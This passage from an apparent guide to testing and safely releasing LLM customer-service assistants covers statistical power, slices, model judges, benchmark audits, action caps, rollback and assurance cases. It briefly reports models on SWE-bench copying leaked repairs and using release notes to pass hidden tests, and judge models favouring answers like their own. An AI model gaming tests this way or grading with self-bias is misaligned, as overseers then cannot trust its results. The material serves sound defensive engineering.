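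Developers who plan to release several changes together should test the whole package, then remove one change at a time and test again. Researchers call this ablation, and Anthropic used it to trace a drop in Claude Code's performance to a word limit.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the assistant passes 95% of the time and the new sentence lowers this to 92%. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which statisticians call 80% power. They also want no more than a 5% chance of seeing a significant difference when nothing has changed. If they test each version on its own independent cases, the number of runs per version is

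*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,060

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of a single pass-or-fail result under each version, and 0.03 is the drop. Detecting a drop half as large would take nearly four times as many runs. With 300 runs per version, the developers would detect the three-point drop about a third of the time.

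They can usually manage with fewer runs by giving both versions the same cases. Some messages are hard for any version, and comparing results case by case stops this difference in difficulty from obscuring the effect of the change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance. If *d* is the share of cases on which the two versions get different results, the formula becomes

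*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − 0.03²) / 0.03²

Each row of the table describes a three-point drop.

| Cases broken | Cases repaired | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 4.6% | 1,060 |
| 5.5% | 2.5% | 690 |
| 4.0% | 1.0% | 430 |

The top row applies when the two versions' failures are unrelated, in which case pairing saves nothing. Pairing probably helps more with a small edit to the instructions than with a new model, since a new model often breaks and fixes many cases at once.

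### Repeating each case

A comparison is uncertain for two reasons. The developers happened to choose these cases and not others, and each case might have gone differently on another run. Miller's general formula separates the two. If the developers run each of *n* cases *K* times on each version and average the results, the variance of the measured difference is

(*ω*² + *σ*<sub>old</sub>²/*K* + *σ*<sub>new</sub>²/*K*) / *n*

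Here *ω*² is the variance across cases in the true change in pass rate, and each *σ*² is the average variance between runs of the same case. Repeating cases shrinks only the *σ*² terms. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6, so detecting smaller differences requires more questions.

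Repeating each test seems to help a lot. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually exceeded variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming puzzles, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduced this threshold to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. A test would detect a true difference exactly at the threshold only about half the time. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for replies to customers.

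Like repeated runs, rewordings of the same message are not independent cases. Miller cites DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The shop's developers should likewise treat all rewordings of one message as a single group.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation. Suppose a model's chances of answering correctly on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions that were above 50% and always fails those that were below it. Repeated runs now agree, but the variance between questions has tripled, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce it.

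### Deciding what blocks a release

Many teams would release the new sentence if they found no significant drop. This rule makes it easier to pass with a small suite, because a drop is rarely statistically significant with only 100 cases. If the new sentence breaks three of those cases and repairs two, the pass rate falls by one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5.4 points to a rise of about 3.4. The developers can't rule out a serious loss, even though they found no significant drop.

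A safer rule is to block the release unless the interval excludes the largest drop the shop will accept. If that limit is three points, the rule blocks the release when the suite has 100 cases, because the interval includes a three-point drop. With 430 cases, of which the sentence breaks 12 and repairs 10, the interval runs from a fall of about 2.6 points to a rise of about 1.7, so the release can go ahead.

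The developers have to choose the limit by judgment, because statistics can't determine how much harm is acceptable. At 10,000 conversations a day, a three-point drop means 300 more bad replies, which the shop might tolerate if they are clumsy but not if they reveal another customer's address. The developers should therefore set different limits for different failures. They should set them before seeing the results, because afterward someone may have a reason to argue for a looser limit.

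### Why slices work better than single cases or one average

The toxicity experiment by Ma and colleagues shows problems with both testing each case separately and testing only average accuracy. They treated every pair of their five GPT-3.5 versions as a possible update, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. If each case were its own regression test, nearly every update would fail. Average accuracy can hide these failures. In 87.9% of the comparisons where it rose, at least one previously correct answer became wrong.

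The regressions were also concentrated in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of a set of 174 GitHub discussions but accounted for 90% of the breakages. Some versions may simply have labelled fewer discussions as toxic, which would amount to raising the threshold. Whatever the cause, a moderator who relied on the model would have missed more abuse, and the average would not have revealed it.

Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of related cases, called slices, and failing a slice only if its score falls by more than a set amount. The shop might use slices for broken parcels, late deliveries and messages in a second language. A serious fault confined to one slice would barely change the overall average but would be obvious in that slice's score. Rechecking only the answers the model seems unsure about would not be a good substitute, because in the toxicity experiment 63.8%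 of regressions occurred where the model had given the same answer in all 20 trial runs.

Choosing slices takes work. Ma and colleagues relied on labels that other researchers had already attached to the discussions. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice for a coding agent. It took SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and grouped those on which the agent had worked in a similar way and mostly had the same result. Each slice contained 5 to 19 problems.

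| Change | Problems solved | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Opus 4.5 | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions on submitting work | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New instructions on using tools | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The counts in the last column are probably too high. Muse and colleagues apparently ran each problem once, and they counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure than before. They also built the slices from the old version's results, so some slices contained only problems that the old version had solved. Such a slice can't improve, and it might look worse even if the old version were rerun.

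To save computation, CASPER runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and predicts which slices got worse, so that developers can check those first. Its order scored 8% to 49% higher than a random one on a measure of how early the worsened slices appear. But these gains, reported by Muse and colleagues, come from the best of 12 variants for each test. When the agent switched from Devstral to Kimi and CASPER ran one problem per slice, the variants scored between 0.42 and 0.48, compared with 0.45 for a random order. A team that picked the wrong variant would therefore have done worse than if it had checked the slices in random order.

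### False alarms from many slices

If the shop divides its cases into 100 slices and tests each at the 5% level, about five will show a significant change even when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. Developers who investigate every alarm will waste days and may soon start ignoring them.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Holm's method sorts the results from strongest to weakest. With 100 slices, the strongest must be significant at 0.05/100, the next at 0.05/99, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison, including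 those a user might prefer not to report.

Stricter tests need more data. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% within one slice takes about 2,500 runs per version at a level of 0.05/100, compared with 1,060 at the ordinary 5% level. Even at the 5% level, a slice of 30 cases, each run once on each version, can reliably reveal only a fall at least as large as 95% to roughly 70%. The shop would do better to name a handful of slices that can block a release and use the rest to decide where to look. If it reruns the five flagged slices on fresh cases, the chance that any false alarm survives is only about one in four.

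The same problem arises when developers compare several versions. Six candidate prompts, for example, make 15 pairs to compare. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about which model was better were justified only after both pairing the models' results on each question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

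### Checking replies against each other

The shop often can't say what the right reply is, but it may know how two replies should be related. A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. Zhou cites a survey that includes this among the methods for finding faults in learned systems. For refunds, the developers could check the following relations:

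- Changing the customer's name does not change the decision.
- Replacing "smashed" with "crushed" does not change it either.
- Doubling the price of an order doubles a full refund.
- Making an order older never makes the refund more generous.

Nobody has to write the correct answer for each message, so the developers can generate thousands of such tests from real conversations. A program can check the results by reading the refund amounts, without anyone judging the wording.

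Because the assistant's replies vary, the developers have to run each wording many times and compare the refund rates. If the assistant grants a refund in 80% of runs for either wording, a single pair of replies, one for each wording, will differ on the refund 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the wording has no effect.

Metamorphic tests can't detect an error that affects both inputs equally. For example, an assistant that refuses everyone a refund passes a test that checks only whether two equivalent requests get the same answer. The tester can also be wrong about which requests are equivalent. "Opened" and "damaged" may look interchangeable, but the shop's policy may treat them differently.

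### Tests that are themselves wrong

A test may fail because the test itself is faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the same 500 problems that Muse and colleagues used. In each problem, an agent has to repair a program, and the repair is accepted if the program then passes hidden tests. OpenAI had already paid for a careful review in 2024, in which three software engineers checked each problem.

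For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct repairs. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

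The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 problems it examined (59.4%), or 16% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole set, because the 138 problems were not a random sample. The faults matter most for strong models, because faulty problems make up a disproportionate share of those that such models still fail.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 problems are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Some of the problems' tests had the opposite fault and let incomplete repairs pass. Developers are less likely to notice this fault because they tend to investigate failures rather than passes.

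The shop can look for both by reading some passing replies as well as failing ones. If a test is faulty, the shop should correct it and rerun it on both versions, because correcting only the tests that the new version fails would bias the comparison towards that version.

### Errors by model judges

A team that needs thousands of verdicts will probably have another language model judge the replies. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents investigated suspicious problems and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 problems as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same problems marked 249. Either count could be wrong, but the agent-assisted review was more lenient, especially towards tests that let incomplete repairs pass.

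A judge's errors make a drop in the pass rate harder to detect, even when its error rates are the same for both versions. Suppose it accepts 60% of bad replies and rejects 2% of good ones. If the true pass rate falls from 95% to 92%, the measured rate falls from 96.1% to 95.0%, a drop of 1.1 points instead of 3. Detecting that smaller drop with separate cases for each version would take about 5,200 runs per version instead of 1,060.

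The judge's errors are more misleading when they differ between versions. Suppose the new version words its mistakes more confidently and the judge accepts 80% of them. The judge then reports a pass rate of 96.6%, so a real drop looks like an improvement, and more runs would only make the false result more convincing. The developers should therefore have people who don't know which version wrote each reply check a random sample of verdicts on both versions. They should also keep the judge's version fixed.

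### Testing the harness

The test harness, the code that feeds cases to a model and scores its answers, can also be faulty. In their experiment with pairs of possible and impossible videos, Huo and colleagues found that their harness for Meta's model V-JEPA 2 had been averaging meaningless zeros into its scores. Fixing this moved accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the results of 11 of the 506 tests. Eight of these went from right under all four settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse.

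Deliberately changing the scoring method, while keeping the model the same, had a larger effect. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% even though the number of tests judged correctly fell from 228 to 226. This was because Huo and colleagues calculated accuracy only over tests with a clear majority among the four settings, and the number of those tests fell from 470 to 442. Of the 214 results that changed, 114 got worse and 100 got better.

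Guessing would score 50% on these tests, so many of the model's answers may have been close to arbitrary and easy to flip. Huo and colleagues also studied only two revisions of one harness, after the fact. But the shop can easily copy their remedy by giving the harness a version number and treating any change to it as a change to the system. The shop should also report how many cases produced no verdict, because a pass rate can rise when difficult cases drop out.

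### Past failures and unseen cases

When a customer reports a bad reply, the developers should add the conversation to the test suite to catch the failure if it returns. They should first run it repeatedly on the old version to see how often it fails, because a rarer failure requires more clean runs before they can call it fixed.

A suite built this way gradually becomes a collection of past failures, so its pass rate no longer estimates performance on ordinary conversations. Developers also start to tune the assistant to the suite. Suppose they try 20 versions of the new sentence, all with a true pass rate of 92%, on the same 300 cases. If the scores vary independently, the best will reach about 95% by luck. If the versions tend to fail on the same cases, luck will raise the best score by less, but it will still be higher than the true pass rate on average.

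Developers can also tune to a test more directly. A developer who sees that a customer with a cracked teapot was refused a refund may add "refund cracked teapots" to the instructions, which makes the test pass but doesn't help a customer with a cracked vase.

The remedy is a held-out set of cases that the developers neither read nor use while making changes. The shop could draw these cases at random from recent conversations and run them only when a version is ready for release. Each run reveals a little about the set, and if the team keeps revising its instructions until the set passes, it becomes another development suite. The shop therefore needs to replace the cases regularly, which is easy with 10,000 new conversations a day.

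Models can be trained on test cases that are public, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, its written reasoning used information from the software's later release notes to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The shop's cases are private, but its developers could still expose the assistant to them by using them as training data or as examples in its instructions.

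### Behaviour that no test touches

Suppose the new sentence works, and the assistant stops refunding orders older than 30 days. But it also starts telling these customers that they have no legal rights even if the product was faulty, which is untrue in many countries. The tests check only whether the assistant issued a refund, so these replies pass in the main suite, every slice and the held-out set. The metamorphic tests pass too, because the assistant says the same thing to everyone.

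Running every case ten more times will not reveal the false claim if nobody thinks to check what the assistant says about the law. Someone who reads whole replies from a random sample of conversations might notice such failures, and the developers could then write tests for them.

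## What can limit the harm of failures that testing misses?

The shop might release its assistant while it still wrongly tells some customers that they have no legal rights. Even a long series of test runs without a failure only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, so the developers should assume that some failures will reach customers and plan for them.

A day's harm is roughly the number of conversations, multiplied by the share that fail and the average harm of a failure. Retraining, filters and better instructions reduce the share that fail, but developers can only estimate that share. Ordinary code can sometimes limit the harm directly, and then developers know the limit exactly.

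### Caps on what the assistant can do

The assistant issues refunds by calling a function in the shop's payment system. The developers add a guard to that function, which rejects any refund that is above €50 or would take the day's total above €1,000. If an update made the assistant refund everyone who asks about a late parcel, and 2,000 customers asked in one day about orders worth €40 each, the assistant would give away €80,000 without the guard. With the guard, the shop can lose at most €1,000 a day in refunds, whatever the assistant writes and however a fraudster words a request.

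This promise holds only if the guard is correct. Its code is short and has a clear specification, so an engineer can read it and test it at €50.00 and €50.01, but it can still contain a bug. For example, if the day's total is €950 and two refunds of €40 arrive at the same moment, each check may read €950 and approve its refund, which takes the total to €1,030. The guard therefore has to check and update the total in a single step.

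The guard must also cover every action that could lose money. If the assistant can issue vouchers, send replacement goods or change the price of an order, the €1,000 limit doesn't apply to those losses, and fraudsters will look for such gaps. The developers should list everything the assistant can do and remove what it doesn't need. They should put the guard inside the payment system, because a check in the code that prepares the assistant's instructions would be easier to bypass.

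The cap allows only 25 refunds of €40 a day, so if 100 customers a day are entitled to one, 75 have to wait for a member of staff. A fraudster who takes the first 25 leaves none for honest customers that day. Because the cap resets daily, the shop could still lose €30,000 if nobody notices the fault for a month, so the guard should alert someone when the day's total gets close to the limit.

Ordinary code can't cap the harm from bad advice in this way, because there is no amount to compare with a limit. If the assistant tells a customer that she has no legal rights, the harm depends on what she does next. She might throw away a faulty heater worth €300, or repeat the claim to her friends. The developers could add a filter for legal claims, which would lower the failure rate but wouldn't cap the harm from the claims it missed. It would also block some harmless replies.

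Developers can't list every sentence that an AI assistant might use to reveal a customer's address, but they can let it read only the records of the customer who has logged in. The assistant then can't disclose another customer's address from the order database, even if someone tricks it.

Zhou proposes testing language-model features in three layers, the first of which contains the guardrails: input validation, content filters, lists of what is allowed or blocked, and policy checks. This layer groups together guardrails that give different kinds of protection. A list of permitted actions, enforced in code, blocks every action that isn't on it, while a content filter that is itself a learned component only makes some failures rarer. A team that treats the two as equivalent may believe it has limited the harm a failure can do when it has only made the failure less common.

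### Falling back to something else

When a guard rejects an action, the shop needs another way to deal with the customer. It could show an ordinary returns form that follows rules a programmer wrote, or pass the conversation to a member of staff. Both are slower than the assistant but fail in more familiar ways.

Engineers have long designed systems to fall back to a safe state when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, which was safe because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. For a refund,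 the safe state is to pay nothing yet and ask a person. There may be no safe state when a customer needs urgent advice about a leaking battery, since silence could hurt her too.

An update usually breaks some cases that the old version of a model handled correctly, so developers can also keep both versions and send the riskiest messages to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this as a proof of concept in August 2026. They ranked the questions in each test by how likely the update was to have broken them and gave the top 10% to the old model. They tried two kinds of warning signal for the ranking. One was the new model's low confidence, and the other was a comparison of the two models' calculations, which required both models to process every question.

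Neither signal was always better. For the update from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics, low confidence caught 40.0% of the negative flips and the comparison caught 26.7%. For the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on short programming tasks, low confidence caught none and the comparison caught 29.4%.

Sending questions back to the old model can prevent negative flips, but it also gives up whatever the update improved on those questions. Of the three results that Sheng and Lu discuss in detail, only the Gemma one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the test's 164 problems. The old model apparently corrected five answers and spoiled two. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, which a team with live customers can't do. The shop's supplier may also withhold the probabilities that these signals are calculated from, or withdraw the old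 model.

### Why several versions fail together

A second program helps only if it is right when the first is wrong. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Suppose three versions each fail with probability *p* on a given input. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

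3*p*² − 2*p*³

For small *p* this is about 3*p*². With *p* at one in a million, a majority fails about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli apply this to a system that runs once a second, which gives a chance of failure within an hour of about 1 in 100 million. They calculate that without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

Knight and Leveson tested whether independence holds. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each version on the same million inputs and compared its results with a trusted program's. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

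Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected from the reported failure rates if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. All the shared faults in the first analysis involved versions from both universities, so the students hadn't simply learned the same bad habits from one teacher. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

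One explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson had studied only one small program, so they limited their conclusion. They said several versions might still be more reliable than one, but by less than the formula predicts.

More testing can't easily justify the formula's assumption that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. To measure how often versions fail together, the team has to observe joint failures. For a very reliable system, this takes as long as testing the whole system without assuming independence.

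### Shared errors among language models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They paired five agent systems with 23 models and had them write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

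Changing the language or the agent often didn't change which inputs caused failures. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

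Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and these groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average falls to 173. Voting was therefore most useful for overruling an unusually bad program. It did not help when two of the three programs shared a mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. The 11 programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, had no failures, so any of them alone would have done better than the average group of three, but nobody could have known this before the million tests.

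Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. So a team can't expect better models to give it more independent second opinions.

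Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so the 60% figure doesn't prove that the models learned the same falsehoods from the same data. The cause matters little to anyone relying on a majority vote, because the vote is wrong either way.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, answering 84.3% of legal questions correctly compared with 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Models can also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

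Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

The shop would probably do better with a second check of a different kind, such as ordinary code that recalculates the refund from the order date and price. Because the code never reads the customer's message, it is unlikely to repeat a language model's misreading of it. The two checks can still share an error if the programmer and the assistant both relied on a shop policy document that gives the wrong refund period.

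### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged rollout, the developers give a new version to a small share of customers and widen the release only if no problem appears. Suppose 1% of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations go to the new version, and it has a fault that appears in one conversation in 500. The chance that the fault appears at all on the first day is

1 − (1 − 1/500)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 18%

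A failure that occurs in 1 of every 500 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 1,500 conversations, or 15 days at 100 conversations a day. If someone notices only one occurrence in five, the rate of noticed failures is 1 in 2,500, and developers need 75 days for the same chance of learning about the failure. A team that widens the release after a week without reported failures has learned very little about faults this rare.

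| Share of conversations | Time for a 95% chance that the fault appears | Time for a 95% chance that someone notices | Average failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 days | 75 days | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.5 days | 7.5 days | 14 |
| 100% | 4 hours | 18 hours | 140 |

A small rollout limits how many more customers a fault affects between a failure and the response to it. A customer who wrongly hears that she has no legal rights may not find out and complain until a week later. In that week, the fault affects about 140 more people after a full release, but only one or two at a 1% rollout. A small rollout doesn't reduce the number of failures that occur before the first one somebody notices. If one failure in five is noticed, the first will on average be the fifth, whether those five take an afternoon or most of a month.

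For less dramatic faults, one complaint doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the old version also makes mistakes. The developers need an A/B test that assigns customers to the two versions at random. If volunteers try the new version first, they may be experienced users who ask different questions from other customers. With 1% of customers on the new version, it takes about 11 days to collect the roughly 1,060 conversations needed to detect a fall in its success rate from 95% to 92%, and somebody has to judge every reply.

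They could also test the new version without showing its replies to customers. Zhou suggests shadow deployments for high-risk uses, in which the model runs alongside the existing process and the team records its outputs without acting on them. The shop could run the new assistant on all 10,000 daily messages this way without sending customers any of its bad replies. It would have to pay for a second set of model calls, and someone would have to judge the replies. The test also couldn't show how customers would respond to the new assistant, so it works better for the first message in a conversation than for the sixth.

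### Monitoring and rollback

Zhou recommends that teams monitor a language-model feature after release by tracking user feedback, how often the model refuses, and what kinds of question people ask, and by periodically rerunning some of their tests on the live system. Rerunning tests can reveal that a supplier has changed the model, even when the team has changed nothing.

A new fault can go unnoticed in a total as easily as in an average. Suppose the shop normally receives 80 complaints a day, and the fault that occurs in one conversation in 500 reaches all customers. It affects 20 people a day, and four of them complain. The total rises from 80 to 84, but it typically varies by about nine by chance. If the shop sorts complaints by subject, it might see complaints about legal rights rise from one a day to five, which would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 200. Sorting helps reveal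 the fault only if somebody has already chosen a category that fits it, so a person should also read some of the complaints in full.

The team should decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the new version. For example, the shop might withdraw a version after one confirmed disclosure of another customer's address, or after three confirmed false statements about the law. Zhou calls such rules predefined stopping criteria and adds that even good tests may not affect what a team does if no rules link results to actions.

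Developers usually withdraw a version through a rollback, which restores the old one. This often removes a fault faster than a new fix, and they don't need to understand the cause first. Even so, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. The shop can roll back a change to its instructions in minutes if it has saved the old text, but it can't restore a model that its supplier has withdrawn. The old version may also be unable to read customer notes that the new one saved in a different format. The developers should therefore practise a rollback before they need one.

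### Actions that cannot be undone

A rollback changes only future conversations. It doesn't recover a refund the shop has already paid or make someone forget another customer's address.

Developers can make some actions reversible by adding a delay. If the payment system holds each refund for 24 hours, developers who discover a fault in the evening can cancel that day's wrong refunds. If the assistant marks an order as deleted but the database keeps it for a month, a mistaken deletion does little damage. If the shop saves conversations, it can search them for bad advice, such as false statements about legal rights, and write to everyone who received it, although some will already have acted on it.

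When delaying an action can't make it safe, the usual safeguard is human approval. Zhou says that people should treat a language model's output as advice when the consequences are serious, and verify it before acting. But reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose an employee reviews 100 proposed refunds a day, five of them wrong, and catches 80% of the wrong ones. One wrong refund still goes through each day. If she also rejects 3% of the correct ones, about three customers a day are denied refunds they should have received.

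The 80% probably won't stay constant. If nearly every proposal is correct, a reviewer can easily get into the habit of approving them all, and the habit may get stronger as the assistant improves. The reviewer should also see the customer's message and the order itself. If the assistant writes that the parcel arrived broken when the customer said she had dropped it, a reviewer who reads only the assistant's summary can't notice the error.

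Adding a second reviewer may help less than it seems to, because a convincing summary can mislead both reviewers, just as the same geometry misled students at two universities. If two people each missed 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors would get past both, but shared mistakes would raise that figure. The shop can measure how well approval works by occasionally submitting a proposal it knows is wrong and recording whether anyone stops it. Its software must cancel any of these proposals that are approved.

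### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The shop now has test results, a guard, a staged rollout, monitoring and staff who approve refunds. An assurance case combines such evidence into one written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Engineers in safety-critical fields call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Zhou cites AMLAS, a framework for building a safety case for a learned component, including a hazard analysis, a data management plan, and evidence that the component works under the conditions it will meet.

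Part of the shop's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds cost at most €1,000 a day | Code review and tests of the guard | No other route to payment |
| Fewer than 1% of replies are unacceptable | 300 clean runs on recent conversations | Reviewers recognise bad replies, and customers' questions stay the same |
| The shop will notice a serious new fault within a week | Sorted complaints and a daily sample of replies | The fault is common enough to appear in them |

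The last column is the most useful because it gives other people something specific to challenge, for example by pointing out a voucher function that nobody mentioned. It also shows the developers which evidence no longer holds after a change. If they edit the assistant's instructions, they need new tests for the second row, but the first row still holds unless they also changed the guard or what the assistant can do.

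Such arguments often go wrong when they combine numbers. Suppose the assistant writes a seriously wrong reply in 1% of conversations, a filter misses 10% of these, and a reviewer misses 20%. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.02% of conversations, or two wrong replies a day. This assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch a wrong reply whether or not the filter missed it. If the replies that get past the filter are the ones that look most reasonable, the reviewer may miss all of them. Ten wrong replies a day would then reach customers, five times the estimate, even though all three rates were accurate.

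An assurance case can also leave out a hazard. If nobody thought about statements on legal rights, the case will have no claim about them, even though every claim in it may be well supported. People who want to release a product are badly placed to spot such gaps. Zhou recommends separating the people who build a feature from the people who challenge the argument for it, as safety engineers and banks do. That should help, but an independent reviewer can overlook the same hazard as the developers.

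### Changing a product after approval

In regulated fields, a regulator may have to accept this argument before release. Changing the product later creates a problem, because the regulator approved the version that the evidence described.

American makers of medical devices normally have to submit a significant change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing it. A company that retrained its model every few months would have to do this repeatedly. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan for an AI device describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, but anything outside the plan may need one.

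The plan commits the company to tests and limits before it has a new model it wants to sell, but it can't require a test for a side effect that neither the company nor the FDA thought of. It also works better for a company that controls its own model than for one that rents a model its supplier may change. Zhou warns that a supplier's change may require a new assessment or even a report to the regulator.

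In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published *ISO/PAS 8800*, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers a component's whole life, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring on the road, and calls for manufacturers to support their claims with an assurance argument. Unlike an FDA plan, it doesn't itself authorize the release of a change. A manufacturer that retrains a component has to work out which parts of its assurance argument still hold.

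Zhou's January 2026 framework is for the people who write and run the tests. It came from work on an assistant that answers questions about using a clinical research platform. The framework sorts changes into tiers by how much testing they need. A new model supplier or a wider purpose for the assistant might require the full set of regression tests and deliberate attacks, while a minor edit to the instructions might need only some of the tests and extra monitoring. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations.

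The tiers save effort, but a short edit to the instructions can have wide effects, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's word limits. The shop could instead decide how much to test based on the harm the changed part could cause. A change to the colour of the chat window would not get the full suite, but an edit to the assistant's greeting still would, because the greeting is part of the input to every later reply, including those about refunds and legal rights.
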